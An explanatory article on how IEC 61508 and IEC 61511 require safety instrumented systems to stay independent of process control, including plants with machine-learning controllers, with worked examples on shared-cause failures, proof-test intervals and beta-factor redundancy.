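# Independence of safety instrumented systems from machine-learning process control

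## How a hazardous plant is controlled and protected

Refineries, chemical works and gas terminals run under automatic control. The basic process control system (BPCS) holds pressures, temperatures and flows where the operators want them. A separate safety instrumented system (SIS) shuts the process down when a measurement passes a set limit. Two International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) standards, IEC 61508 and IEC 61511, set rules for building the SIS and keeping it independent of the BPCS. The committees wrote those rules with human-programmed controllers in mind, but in some plants the controller is now a machine-learning model. This raises the questions of how much protection the SIS still gives when nobody wrote down what the controller does, and whether machine learning could do part of the SIS's work.

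### A vessel and its two systems

In a simple example plant, a vessel holds flammable gas under pressure. Gas enters through a feed valve and leaves through an outlet pipe. A sensor called a pressure transmitter sends its reading as a signal to a controller, which opens or closes the feed valve a little at a time to hold the pressure at, say, 10 bar. The transmitter, controller and valve together form the plant's BPCS. In the 2003 edition of IEC 61511, which the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional Safety* (2009) reprints unchanged, a BPCS makes the process operate in the desired manner but performs no safety function for which anyone claims a rated level of reliability.

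The controller can handle most disturbances. According to *Safety Instrumented Systems*, a course text from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (Lundteigen, 2026), the others may start in another system, in an outside event, or in the control system's own hardware or software. For example, if a downstream valve slams shut, gas keeps coming in but none leaves, and the pressure rises. The controller may close the feed valve in time, but it will not if that valve has stuck open or the pressure transmitter has frozen at 10 bar.

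The SIS covers that case with three parts of its own. The sensor is a second pressure transmitter. The logic solver, usually a programmable controller built for safety duty, compares the reading with a fixed limit, say 14 bar. The final element, the device that carries out the protective action, is a shutdown valve on the feed line. When the reading passes the limit, the logic solver switches off the signal to a solenoid-operated valve, and the shutdown valve closes. This chain, which carries out one protective action against one hazard, is called a safety instrumented function (SIF). A real SIS runs many SIFs on the same logic solver, so they are not independent of one another. Lundteigen considers this generally acceptable, because each SIF responds to its own scenario and two scenarios seldom coincide.

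A demand is an event that requires the SIF to act, such as the blocked outlet together with the stuck feed valve. Routine tests and false trips are not demands. The safe state is the condition the SIF must bring about, in which the hazard cannot occur. For the vessel, this means the feed is shut and the pressure is no longer rising. The SIS must hold the process in the safe state until someone resets it, unless the plant's safety specification provides otherwise.

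Designers also arrange for the parts to fail towards the safe state. A spring shuts the valve when power is lost, and a transmitter that detects an internal fault sends a reading outside its valid range. This design causes occasional unnecessary shutdowns. Not every process can be made safe by stopping it. Some chemical reactions must run to completion or they run away, and a nuclear plant has to keep its cooling water moving. IEC 61511 allows for safe states that exist only while the process is continuously controlled.

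### Conventional and learned controllers

An engineer writes down the rule that a conventional controller follows. For the vessel, the rule might be to close the feed valve by a further 2 per cent for every tenth of a bar above 10. Anyone can read that rule, work out what it gives at 13 bar and check the program against it.

A learned controller uses a mathematical model with many adjustable numbers, often a neural network, instead of such a rule. Engineers choose the model and a measure of good performance. A training program then adjusts the numbers, using plant records or simulator trials, until the model's valve movements score well. These numbers determine what the model does at 13 bar, but usually the only practical way to find out is to run it.

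The first verification problem listed in ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI and functional safety reprinted in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), is the lack of a specification in advance. Lundteigen's chapter *Functional Safety* (2026) says that a specification does exist, but only implicitly in the training data, which makes it vaguer than a written one. Either way, the training data take the place of a written specification. TR 5469 warns that a model is wrong wherever its training data miss important cases, and that further observation can make this worse because common conditions begin to outweigh rare and critical ones.

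A SIF in a process plant typically meets less than one demand a year. A year of the vessel's records may therefore include thousands of hours near 10 bar but no time above 14 bar, so the learned controller must extrapolate when the pressure approaches the trip limit. A simulator can supply the missing data, but only for upsets that someone thought to simulate.

Learned models vary in how opaque they are. Where known science links the inputs to the output, TR 5469 accepts that a model can be transparent and complete enough for engineers to show that it is compatible with functional safety requirements. Models that keep learning in service are at the other extreme, because their behaviour moves steadily away from what the engineers tested.

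### The layers around the vessel

The SIS is one of several protection layers. IEC 61511 defines a protection layer as any independent means of lowering risk, whether it controls the process, prevents the hazardous event or limits the harm. The standard's diagram shows the layers as rings around the process. From the inside out, they are control and monitoring, prevention, mitigation, plant emergency response and community emergency response.

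As pressure rises, these layers act roughly in order. The vessel's design comes first, since thick walls leave a margin above normal pressure. The BPCS tries to bring the pressure back to 10 bar. At 12 bar, say, an alarm sounds, and an operator may cut the feed by hand. Lundteigen points out that the operator relies on the control system's screens and often acts through it, so this layer and the BPCS are not fully independent. At 14 bar the SIF closes the shutdown valve. At 16 bar the pressure pushes open a relief valve, a mechanical device with no electronics, which sends gas to the flare.

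If the vessel still leaks, the aim is to limit the release. Gas detectors trigger an emergency shutdown, which cuts power to anything that could ignite the gas cloud. Fire walls and dikes help contain fire and spilled liquid. The next measures are evacuating the site and warning the neighbours. The detectors and the emergency shutdown are usually safety instrumented systems separate from the one that protects the vessel, because the failure of a shared logic solver could disable all of these functions.

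Sources classify the layers differently. The diagram in IEC 61511 puts mechanical protection under prevention, while *Introduction*, a set of lecture slides by Lundteigen and Rausand, puts relief valves and rupture discs under mitigation. The classification matters much less than the slides' premise that each layer is independent of the others. A relief valve provides its full protection if it opens regardless of what has gone wrong in the controller. If the same blockage can disable both the relief valve and the pressure sensor, the plant has fewer independent layers than the diagram shows.

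### Safety integrity levels

How good a SIF has to be depends on the risk it must remove. The plant's engineers estimate how often the hazardous event would happen without the SIF, compare that with what they can tolerate, and assign the difference to the SIF and the other layers. The SIF's share becomes a maximum probability of failure on demand (PFD), the average chance that the function does not work when a demand comes. One divided by the PFD is the risk reduction factor. The standards group these values into four safety integrity levels (SILs):

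| SIL | PFD, demand mode | Risk reduction factor | Dangerous failures per hour, continuous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

Lundteigen works through a case in which a safety instrumented function (SIF) has a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.005, which is in the SIL 2 band and means the function may fail once in 200 demands. The rate of hazardous events is the demand rate times the PFD, so with one demand a year the event should happen about once in 200 years. This calculation is valid only if whatever caused the demand has not also damaged the SIF.

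The last column covers continuous-mode functions, which operate all the time instead of waiting for a demand. If one fails dangerously, the hazard follows unless someone intervenes, whereas a dangerous failure of a demand-mode SIF leads to harm only if the process or the BPCS also fails. Train signalling works in continuous mode, but such functions are rare in process plants. They are measured by their rate of dangerous failures per hour, because there is no separate demand rate to multiply by a probability of failure.

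IEC 61508 applies the same hourly measure to SIFs that face more than one demand a year. Lundteigen reports some debate about that dividing line and suspects the choice was partly pragmatic. However, the two measures nearly agree at one demand a year. A year has 8,760 hours, so 10⁻⁵ failures an hour is about 0.09 failures a year, while a PFD of 0.1 gives 0.1.

Process plants mostly need SIL 1 and SIL 2, and occasionally SIL 3, because several protection layers share the risk reduction. IEC 61511 directs designers to avoid SIL 4 where they reasonably can, since few organisations could maintain that performance over the life of a plant. Railway signalling runs at SIL 4 because it has almost no other protection layers.

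### Random and systematic failure

IEC 61511 divides failures into random hardware failures and systematic failures, and a calculated PFD covers only the random ones.

Random hardware failures come from wear and decay. A valve stem corrodes, or the electronics in a transmitter age. Nobody can tell when a particular valve will stick, but a large number of similar valves fail at a fairly steady rate. An engineer can calculate a PFD from that rate and the interval between tests.

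A systematic failure has a definite cause in a specification, design, installation or procedure, and it recurs whenever the same conditions do. If someone typed the vessel's trip limit as 41 bar instead of 14, the SIF will not trip at any pressure between 14 and 41 bar. Only correcting the program removes the fault, since a new logic solver running the same program would fail in the same way. According to the standard, engineers can deliberately induce a systematic failure by simulating its cause, but they cannot give it a statistical rate because the events that lead to it are hard to foresee.

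Software fails only systematically, because it does not wear out. Given the same inputs and internal state, a program produces the same output every time, so if that output is wrong, it has been wrong since installation. (A damaged memory chip can corrupt a program, but that is a hardware failure.) The same is true of a learned controller whose parameters stay fixed after training. If the model misjudges a fast pressure rise with cold feed gas, it will misjudge every identical rise, and so will an identical copy running as a backup. A reviewer may be able to trace a mistake in written code to a specific line, but a trained network has no such line, so engineers usually change the data or the training and then test again.

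A learned model's error rate, such as one wrong output in a thousand, depends on how often the tests included conditions that the model handles badly. The errors may look random, but the same model will make them more often in a plant where those conditions are more common.

Failure rates don't cover design mistakes, so the standards address them by regulating how people work. A higher SIL sets stricter requirements for hardware architecture, programming methods, tools and procedures. Lundteigen gives this as a reason to keep SILs even though the PFD already measures how likely the system is to fail on demand.

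### The standards and their neighbours

Until the 1980s, safety logic ran on electromechanical relays. When programmable controllers arrived, many engineers doubted that they belonged in a safety system. Lundteigen gives four reasons: relay circuits seemed easier to understand and verify, software faults could stay hidden for years, a small program change could introduce a new fault, and there was no accepted method for writing safety software. IEC 61508, first published in 1998, grew out of the industry's work on those doubts. Machine learning now faces much the same objections.

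IEC 61508 is a generic standard. The stated aims of its first part, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010, second edition), are to help committees write standards for particular sectors and to be used directly where no sector standard exists. IEC 61511 is the version for the process industry, and the second edition of its first part is IEC's *Functional safety* (2016).

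In practice, manufacturers develop logic solvers to IEC 61508 and have an outside body certify them. Plant owners and engineering companies follow IEC 61511 when they choose, configure, run and maintain the equipment. The 2003 edition of IEC 61511 refers anyone who writes a device's built-in software, or who programs in a general-purpose language such as C or Java, to IEC 61508.

Both are International Standards, which not every document with an ISO or IEC number is. A draft International Standard normally passes from a working draft through a committee draft and an enquiry draft to a final draft, under the joint directives of ISO/IEC (2026), and national bodies comment along the way. Three other kinds of document ask for less agreement or set no requirements at all. ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, describes them as follows:

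- A technical specification (TS) covers work that is still developing, or on which the members cannot yet agree. ISO publishes it for immediate use and for feedback, and it may later become an International Standard.
- A publicly available specification (PAS) meets an urgent need on the strength of consensus in a working group or an outside organisation. It lasts six years at most; then ISO converts or withdraws it.
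- A technical report (TR) informs its readers, for example about the state of the art, and specifies no requirements.

The main documents on AI and functional safety are a technical specification (ISO/IEC TS 22440), a publicly available specification for road vehicles (ISO/PAS 8800) and a technical report (ISO/IEC TR 5469). An assessor can check a plant against IEC 61511, but TR 5469 contains no requirements for a plant to meet.

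An International Standard binds a plant only where a law, a regulator or a contract requires it. Lundteigen notes that in Norway the offshore regulator refers to IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 in its rules on safety instrumented systems, while the directorate responsible for most onshore industry lets companies choose for themselves.

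## What IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 require of the separation

Under IEC 61511, a plant owner can either build and run the vessel's basic process control system as a safety system, under the full standard, or leave it as ordinary control equipment and keep the safety instrumented system independent of it. Few owners choose the first option. Ed Marszal, who heads the safety consultancy Kenexis and has worked on the standard's US committee since 1994, argues that it generally makes a plant impossible to run, because every set point change would need formal approval and paperwork.

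For everyone else, the central requirement is clause 11.2.4, under which designers must make the SIS separate from the BPCS and independent of it "to the extent that the safety integrity of the SIS is not compromised". A cable between the two systems, or even a shared valve, is acceptable if no failure on the BPCS side can stop the SIF from performing as its SIL requires.

Other clauses limit how reliable engineers may assume the BPCS to be, how much protection they may count it as providing, and which devices it may share with the SIS. The edition in force dates from 2016, with an amendment in 2017. Plants built to the 2003 edition still operate, and their owners have to evaluate whether those systems are safe enough, according to IEC TR 61511-4, a technical report that IEC published in 2020 to explain the changes. The two editions compare as follows:

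| Subject | 2003 edition (superseded) | 2016 edition (in force) |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous failures of an unqualified BPCS | 8.2.2: assume no fewer than 10⁻⁵ an hour | 8.2.2: same figure, for the BPCS as the cause of a demand |
| Risk reduction credit for a BPCS layer | 9.4.2: below 10 | 9.3.2: 10 or less |
| Number of BPCS layers per accident sequence | No limit stated | 9.3.4: one if the BPCS started the sequence, otherwise two |
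| Independence of those layers | Covered by 9.5 | 9.3.5: from the cause and from each other |
| Common cause failure between layers | 9.5 | 9.4 |
| Separation | 11.2.4: a duty on the design of the BPCS | 11.2.4: a duty on the design of the SIS |
| Shared devices | 11.2.10: analysis if a failure upsets control and causes a demand | 11.2.10: analysis if a failure may cause a demand and also disable the SIF |
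| Manual shutdown | 11.2.8 | 11.2.8 |

### How far engineers may trust the controller

Clause 8.2.2 treats the controller as a possible cause of accidents. Engineers may not assume that dangerous failures of the vessel's BPCS will place demands on the SIF at a rate below 10⁻⁵ per hour, or about one failure in 11 years. This rate covers failures of anything that correct control depends on, including the pressure transmitter, the feed valve and the operator.

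If the safety instrumented function fails once in 200 demands and the basic process control system (BPCS) fails once in 11 years, the calculated rate of overpressure from BPCS failure is about once in 2,300 years. An engineer who could claim one BPCS failure in 100 years would calculate a rate of once in 20,000 years without changing anything in the plant. The guidance in IEC 61511-2 justifies the limit on the claimed BPCS failure rate by systematic failures. Only the management system and techniques that IEC 61511 prescribes make such failures rare enough to support a lower rate, and an ordinary BPCS has not been subject to them.

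A BPCS can also prevent accidents. Marszal's standard example in the Kenexis podcast is a fired heater, in which a burner heats liquid flowing through tubes. If the flow drops, the tubes can overheat and burst, so a SIF shuts off the fuel. Because restarting the heater is slow and expensive, many operators delay the SIF's trip where the tubes can stand it, and program the BPCS to turn the burner down to a minimum flame first. The vessel's BPCS could similarly have a vent routine, for example one that opens a valve to the flare at 13 bar.

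Clause 9.3.2 of IEC 61511 edition 2 limits the risk reduction factor claimed for a basic process control system (BPCS) protection layer to at most 10. The 2003 edition required the factor to be below 10 for an ordinary BPCS and applied the full standard to claims above 10, so neither rule covered a claim of exactly 10. Companies commonly claimed 10 anyway, and Derbyshire (2016), in *The long awaited IEC 61511 edition 2*, describes the new wording as bringing the standard into line with that practice.

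Both caps are at the lower boundary of SIL 1. An owner who wants to claim more for a BPCS has to build it to the standard, even if it has a good operating record. Not every BPCS layer qualifies for the full risk reduction factor of 10. The guidance calls for a reliability analysis or data from earlier use, a written specification of the layer's function, and control over who can change or bypass it.

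IEC 61508 has a matching rule. It refers to the plant or machine as the equipment under control, and it sets four conditions for leaving that equipment's control system outside the safety-related systems:

- Operating experience in a similar application, a recognised reliability analysis or an industry database must support the claimed rate of dangerous failure.
- The claimed rate may not be lower than 10⁻⁵ an hour.
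- Engineers must identify all reasonably foreseeable dangerous failure modes and take them into account in the safety requirements.
- The control system must be independent of the safety-related systems and of the other measures that reduce risk.

If the control system cannot meet these conditions, it becomes a safety-related system itself and needs a SIL.

### How many layers one control system can provide

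The vessel's BPCS now has three functions that affect the risk of overpressure: the loop that holds the pressure at 10 bar, the alarm at 12 bar and the vent routine at 13 bar. A single fault in the control system might disable all three. Clause 9.3.4, new in the 2016 edition, therefore limits how many of them an analysis may rely on in any one accident sequence.

If the control loop fails and pushes the pressure up, the engineers may credit either the alarm or the vent routine, but not both. If someone closes a manual outlet valve by mistake, the engineers may credit both, because the BPCS did not start the sequence, for a combined risk reduction factor of at most 100.

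Clause 9.3.5 also requires each credited layer to be independent enough to support its claim. If the loop failed because its transmitter froze at 10 bar, a vent routine that reads the same transmitter will do nothing, so it earns no credit for that sequence. Marszal's rule of thumb is that two functions in one BPCS need their own transmitters, input cards, output cards and valves, and may share only the central processor. In his fault tree calculations, which trace how combinations of component failures lead to an accident, two layers that share only a processor can reach a combined factor of 100 but never 1,000. The standard's guidance gives a more cautious example, in which the vent has its own logic solver within the BPCS and a quantitative analysis must support the combined claim.

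Control systems often include a "hot backup" controller that takes over when the primary controller fails. Vendors describe this as redundancy, but a note to clause 9.3.5 states that the two controllers are not independent, because they share a backplane, firmware, diagnostics and the mechanism that switches between them. The backup also takes over only if the primary's failure is detected, so a controller that is running normally but holding the feed valve open by mistake would not trigger the switch.

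The standard is stricter when the instruments together must reduce risk by a factor of more than 10,000. The vessel would exceed that threshold if it needed a factor of 20,000, with 2,000 from the SIF and 10 from the vent routine. Designers must first look for a way to reduce this requirement, for instance by changing the process or adding protection that does not rely on instruments. If they cannot, they must calculate the risk with the dependencies between the SIS and the other layers included.

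### Separation, independence and diversity

For smaller claims, engineers may assess common cause failures by judgement or by calculation under clause 9.4. The assessment must cover common cause failures between protection layers and between each layer and the BPCS. It must consider independence, diversity and physical separation.

Physical separation means putting the two systems' equipment in different places. The vessel's two pressure transmitters can connect to it at different points, with their cables on different routes and their controllers in different cabinets, so that a fire in one cabinet leaves the other system working.

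Functional independence means that one system can do its job whatever the other does. If the logic solver fetched its 14-bar limit from the BPCS over the plant network at every start-up, the SIF would depend on the BPCS even if the two systems were in different buildings.

Diversity means using different equipment or methods for the two systems. Two transmitters of the same model share any fault in their firmware, however far apart they are. Using a second manufacturer or a different measuring principle reduces the risk of a shared fault but may not remove it. Kenexis notes that two separate connections to the same process fluid can plug at the same time and for the same reason.

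Engineers allocate risk reduction to the layers early in a project, before anyone has chosen the transmitters or laid out the cabinets, so some common causes are not yet visible. Both editions address this in a note, and engineers are expected to revisit the SIF's requirements once the design is complete. Many companies hold a separate review for this after the main risk study, with a smaller group of instrument and control specialists.

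### Devices that serve both systems

The vessel would be cheaper with one pressure transmitter instead of two. If that transmitter froze at 10 bar, the controller would detect no fault and leave the feed valve as it was. A blocked outlet would then raise the pressure, and the logic solver, reading the same 10 bar, would not trip. A drift down to 5 bar would be worse, because the controller would open the feed valve further and cause the overpressure itself.

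Under clause 11.2.10, the SIS may not use a BPCS device whose failure could both place a demand on the SIF and make the SIF fail dangerously, unless an analysis confirms that the overall risk is acceptable. The 2003 wording covered more devices, requiring an analysis wherever the failure of a shared device upset the control function and so caused a demand, even if the SIF could still respond.

Whether the failure of a shared transmitter is dangerous depends on the direction in which it fails. If the transmitter fails high, for example at 20 bar, the controller closes the feed valve and the SIF trips, so the plant loses production but stays safe. Kenexis treats shared signals as a problem only where one failure both starts the hazard and weakens the SIS. Extra transmitters can prevent a single failure from doing both. With three transmitters and a logic solver that trips when any two read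 high, one frozen instrument might give the controller a false reading, but the other two would still cause the shutdown valve to close.

When one device's failure can both cause a demand on a safety instrumented function (SIF) and disable that function, the exception for analysis is narrow in practice. Kenexis considers sharing such a device a clear breach that engineers often cannot "assess away" without rigorous mathematical proof, which they often will not obtain. If a shared transmitter's failure causes the demand, the SIF is already disabled when the demand arrives, and its probability of failure on demand (PFD) no longer applies.

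The certification company exida finds that plants share the final element more often than any other device. If the vessel used its feed valve for both control and shutdown, a stuck valve would defeat both systems. A shared valve would also bring the BPCS equipment that drives it, including its software, under the SIL requirements. The valve itself would need either certification or a documented record of earlier use, together with an analysis of common cause failures.

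The same principle applies to control functions that run inside the SIS. Under clause 11.2.2, any of their hardware or software that can harm a SIF counts as part of the SIS and must meet the highest SIL among the functions it can affect. Designers try to avoid this requirement by making the extra functions non-interfering. For example, a program that compares the shutdown valve's actual position with its commanded position can run in the logic solver as long as the trip still works when the program fails.

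### Signals between the systems and the manual shutdown

Notes to clause 11.2.4 allow the two systems to exchange operating information. Most of it flows from the SIS to the BPCS, so operators can see on their usual screens whether the shutdown valve is open and whether a trip has occurred. This flow is fairly harmless, provided a fault in the BPCS cannot disturb the SIS.

Kenexis lists two signals that the BPCS routinely sends to the SIS. A reset lets the SIS reopen the shutdown valve after a trip. A bypass suspends a SIF, for example while a technician tests its transmitter. An accidental bypass is a dangerous failure because the SIF will not respond to a real demand.

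The 2016 edition of IEC 61511 requires equipment or procedures to confirm that the right information has arrived, and wrong data from the basic process control system (BPCS) must not compromise safety. One method is to let the BPCS write only to a few named variables in the safety instrumented system (SIS). Engineers must also test the connection under abnormal conditions such as a data overload. Under the 2003 edition, as reprinted by the Bureau of Indian Standards, the BPCS becomes safety-related if operators select bypasses in it and a BPCS failure could then stop the SIS from acting.

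In case the logic solver fails, clause 11.2.8 requires a manual means of operating the final elements that does not depend on it, unless the plant's safety specification provides otherwise. At the vessel, this could be a push button that cuts power to the solenoid, so that the spring closes the shutdown valve even if both controllers have stopped responding.

### Separate, interfaced and integrated designs

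Since the clauses set conditions and leave the layout open, manufacturers sell systems with very different degrees of connection. The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate?* (2017), a guide from a UK industry group, sorts them into four designs:

- An air-gapped design has separate logic solvers, networks, engineering software and workstations, often from different suppliers.
- An interfaced design adds a simple data link between the two logic solvers.
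- An integrated design keeps separate logic solvers and input and output modules but puts them on a common network, sometimes with one engineering workstation for both.
- A common design runs control and safety functions in the same logic solver.

When the guide appeared, integrated systems were increasingly prevalent and common ones still few.

The main reasons to connect the systems are cost and information. ABB, which makes both kinds of controller, argues that running control and safety in a common controller lets a plant share expensive field equipment and wiring. Full integration also gives the plant's maintenance software access to trip histories, valve condition and diagnostics from the safety functions. The vendor blog Emerson Automation Experts adds that using fewer instruments simplifies piping and sometimes means fewer leaks to the air. Better diagnostics could also improve safety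 if they help the plant find a sticking shutdown valve sooner.

Some safety specialists see strict separation as a convenience more than a principle. Jenkins and Goble (2016), in *Single BMS White Paper*, describe the ban on common equipment as a simple rule that spares less experienced designers a detailed analysis. GlobalSpec's *Safety Instrumented Systems Verification*, a book chapter on combined designs, reports that this analysis can be extensive and usually ends in complete separation anyway, though it may be worthwhile where there is a strong reason to combine.

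The 61508 Association does not oppose integrating the control system with the SIS, but its guide describes what a plant loses with each step toward integration. Air-gapped systems tend to come from different vendors and design teams, which gives some assurance against common-cause failures without anyone having to prove it. In an integrated or common system, one vendor may supply both the control system and the SIS. The vendor then has to design diversity in, and an outside body has to certify it. The same engineers may also program, modify and maintain both systems, so a misunderstanding about the vessel could end up in both the controller and the trip logic. The association recommends separate documents and test procedures for the SIS, and preferably separate teams.

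Engineers change a basic process control system far more often than a safety instrumented system. With separate logic solvers, a change to a pressure control loop leaves the safety program untouched. If the systems share a logic solver, the two programs may run on the same processor, and it is harder to show that a change to one has not affected the other, even with certified tools to keep them apart.

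Security risks also grow with integration. An integrated system can keep the SIS in its own network zone behind a firewall, but a workstation that serves both systems crosses that boundary, and a common design puts everything in one zone. Clause 8.2.4, added in the 2016 edition, requires a security risk assessment of the SIS and whatever connects to it. Derbyshire objects that the standard requires plants to identify threats but does not specify what they must do about them in later phases.

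### A learned controller under the same clauses

None of the separation clauses mentions machine learning. If the vessel's owner replaces the conventional pressure controller with a neural network that is not qualified to IEC 61511, the same rules apply as for any other unqualified BPCS. Its assumed reliability and risk reduction credit are capped, and the SIS must remain independent of it. The 2003 edition bars artificial intelligence in only one clause, which applies to the SIS itself when a plant wants to use a general-purpose programmable controller as a SIL 2 logic solver based on its past record.

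This neutrality about control methods works because the SIF does not depend on how the controller reaches its decisions. A logic solver set to trip at 14 bar will do so whether a written rule or a neural network has left the feed valve open. The logic solver and a neural-network controller also share little software, which helps with diversity.

The number of demands a learned controller will place on the SIF is hard to estimate. Engineers may not assume a dangerous failure rate below 10⁻⁵ an hour for a controller, but this limit is not evidence that a particular controller achieves that rate. If the learned controller drove the vessel into overpressure once a year, the SIF, which fails once in 200 demands, would allow an accident about once in 200 years, rather than the calculated once in 2,300. IEC 61508 requires supporting data from a similar application and a list of the foreseeable dangerous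 failure modes. Both are harder to provide for a new model whose workings nobody can interpret than for a type of control loop that has been used for decades.

Under the guidance to IEC 61511, a function credited as a protection layer should have a written specification of how it works and should be tested after any change that could affect it. A conventional vent routine running beside the neural network can meet these expectations, but the network's own tendency to lower the pressure in time probably cannot, even if it usually works.

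A note to clause 17 of the 2016 edition, which covers modification, also suggests reviewing changes to the BPCS for their effect on the nature or frequency of demands on the SIS. Replacing or retraining the control algorithm is a clear candidate for such a review. A plant that installed the network inside the SIS logic solver would face much stricter requirements, because under clause 11.2.2 the network would count as part of the SIS unless the designers could show that it cannot harm a SIF.

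### Legal force in the US, the UK and the EU

IEC TR 61511-4 describes IEC 61511 as good engineering practice in many countries and a regulatory requirement in a growing number. In the US, the UK and the EU, it is influential mostly as good practice. The main laws on major accident hazards there set general duties and do not name it as the way to meet them.

The US rule on process safety management, 29 CFR 1910.119, requires employers to document that their equipment complies with recognised and generally accepted good engineering practices. Paragraph (j) covers maintenance of emergency shutdown systems, sensors, alarms and interlocks. The International Society of Automation publishes the IEC text as an American standard, and the identical US version of the guidance, ANSI/ISA-61511-2, dates from 2018. Departing from the standard does not automatically break the law, but the employer has to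 justify the alternative as good practice.

In the UK, the Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations require operators to take all measures necessary to prevent major accidents. The current British Standard, BS EN 61511-1, is identical to the IEC text with its 2017 amendment. Derbyshire reports that when the UK regulator reviews a plant before it starts up, it looks for evidence of the functional safety assessment that IEC 61511 requires at that stage. An operator without one would have to explain why.

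The EU's Seveso III Directive (2012/18/EU) places a similar general duty on operators, and its Annex III lists what their safety management systems must cover. The European standards bodies have adopted IEC 61511 as EN 61511. Their national members must therefore publish it as a national standard, but adoption alone does not bind plants.

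## How much protection is lost when control and safety share a cause of failure

Suppose the vessel's controller fails dangerously once in ten years, every such failure places a demand on the SIF, and the SIF's PFD is 0.005. Demand rate times PFD then gives an accident frequency of 0.1 × 0.005 = 0.0005 a year, or once in 2,000 years. (The relief valve would lower it further, but the arithmetic is simpler without it.)

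This figure holds only if the control failure and the SIF failure are independent. A note in the 2003 edition of IEC 61511, as reprinted by the Bureau of Indian Standards, defines two events as dependent if the probability that both occur differs from the product of their separate probabilities.

### The ceiling that a shared cause sets

Suppose now that 5 per cent of control failures also disable the SIF, for example because both systems lose the same power supply. In those cases the accident follows every time. In the other 95 per cent the SIF has its usual PFD, so the accident frequency is:

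0.1 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.005) ≈ 0.0055 a year

That is about once in 180 years, eleven times as often as before. The shared cause contributes 0.005 per year to the total, and all the SIF's own failures together contribute less than 0.0005 per year.

If c is the fraction of demands whose cause also disables the SIF, the risk reduction factor is 1 / (c + (1 − c) × PFD). Even a SIF that never failed on its own would leave the c term in place, so the factor can never exceed 1/c, whatever the SIL:

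| SIF's own PFD | No shared cause | c = 0.1% | c = 1% | c = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 (SIL 1) | 20 | 19.6 | 16.8 | 10.3 |
| 0.005 (SIL 2) | 200 | 167 | 67 | 18.3 |
| 0.0005 (SIL 3) | 2,000 | 667 | 95 | 19.8 |
| Ceiling (1/c) | none | 1,000 | 100 | 20 |

With a shared fraction of 5 per cent, upgrading the SIF from SIL 2 to SIL 3 raises the risk reduction from 18.3 to 19.8. Removing the shared cause while keeping the SIF at SIL 2 would raise it from 18.3 to 200.

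The SIL 2 function delivers SIL 2 performance only if c stays below about 0.5 per cent, or one control failure in 200. A vessel whose controller fails once in ten years would take 2,000 years to produce 200 failures, so no plant can confirm this figure from its own records. Engineers have to justify it from the design, which is a good reason for the standard to require separation rather than just a low estimate of c.

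A single shared instrument can produce a shared fraction close to 5 per cent. The worked example in The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024) uses a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ an hour, or 0.0044 a year, for dangerous pressure transmitter failures that self-tests do not detect. The rate comes from a handbook by SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute. If the vessel's controller and SIF shared one transmitter, and each such failure drove the pressure up, these failures would account for 4.4 per cent of the 0.1 control failures a year. They would also cause an accident about once in 230 years, however good the rest of the SIF was.

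The ceiling applies only to demands with a shared cause. If half the vessel's demands came from blocked outlets unrelated to the SIF, the accident frequency in the 5 per cent case would be about 0.003 a year instead of 0.0055.

### How proof tests determine the PFD

When diagnostics detect a dangerous failure, it lasts only until someone repairs it, often within hours. An undetected failure, such as a shutdown valve stuck open, lasts until a demand exposes it or the next proof test, in which technicians check the SIF for hidden faults.

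If undetected dangerous failures occur at a constant rate λ, the chance that the SIF has already failed climbs from zero just after a test to about λT just before the next one, where T is the test interval. The average is about λT/2. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Demand Modes and Performance Measures for Reliability*, define the PFD as this average over the interval. For a SIF without redundant parts and with a rate of 10⁻⁶ an hour, the results are:

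| Proof test | Average PFD | Risk reduction factor | Band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every year | 0.0044 | 228 | SIL 2 |
| Every two years | 0.0088 | 114 | SIL 2 |
| Every three years | 0.0131 | 76 | SIL 1 |

The SIF no longer meets SIL 2 once the test interval reaches 20,000 hours, or about two years and three months. A plant that postpones a test to avoid a shutdown can therefore drop from SIL 2 to SIL 1 with no change to the equipment. The chance of failure also rises above its average late in the interval, reaching about 0.026 just before a three-yearly test.

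These figures assume that each test finds every hidden fault. The 61508 Association describes a valve test that strokes and times the valve but does not check for leaks. It misses internal leakage, which makes up 15 per cent of the valve's failures, and those faults remain until an overhaul returns the valve to as-new condition. If yearly tests of the whole SIF missed the same share and overhauls came every ten years, the PFD would be 0.85 × 0.0044 + 0.15 × 0.0438, or about 0.0103, which is just outside SIL 2.

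### Redundant channels and the beta factor

Designers can lower the PFD by fitting two shutdown valves in series, so that either one can stop the feed. If the valves failed independently, the average PFD would be (λT)²/3. With the same failure rate and yearly tests, this gives 0.000026, which is in the SIL 4 band. The figure is hard to believe, because dirty gas or one technician's mistake could jam both valves.

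The beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975, corrects for this. Beta (β) is the fraction of a channel's failures that come from a cause affecting all the channels, where a channel is one of the redundant paths, here a valve. For two channels of which either is sufficient, Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, give:

PFD ≈ [(1 − β)λT]²/3 + βλT/2

With β at 5 per cent, the PFD is 0.00024 and the risk reduction factor is about 4,100. The second term accounts for nine tenths of the PFD. One valve alone gives a risk reduction factor of 228, so adding the second multiplies that factor by about 18. The gain cannot exceed 20 at this β, because 1/β limits the gain from redundancy just as 1/c limits the gain from the SIF.

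The usual source for β is a checklist of 37 questions in IEC 61508-6. It gives values of 0.5 to 5 per cent for logic solvers and 1 to 10 per cent for sensors and final elements. Rausand and Lundteigen report criticism that many questions are ambiguous, that the scores look somewhat arbitrary and that one or two improvements may leave β unchanged.

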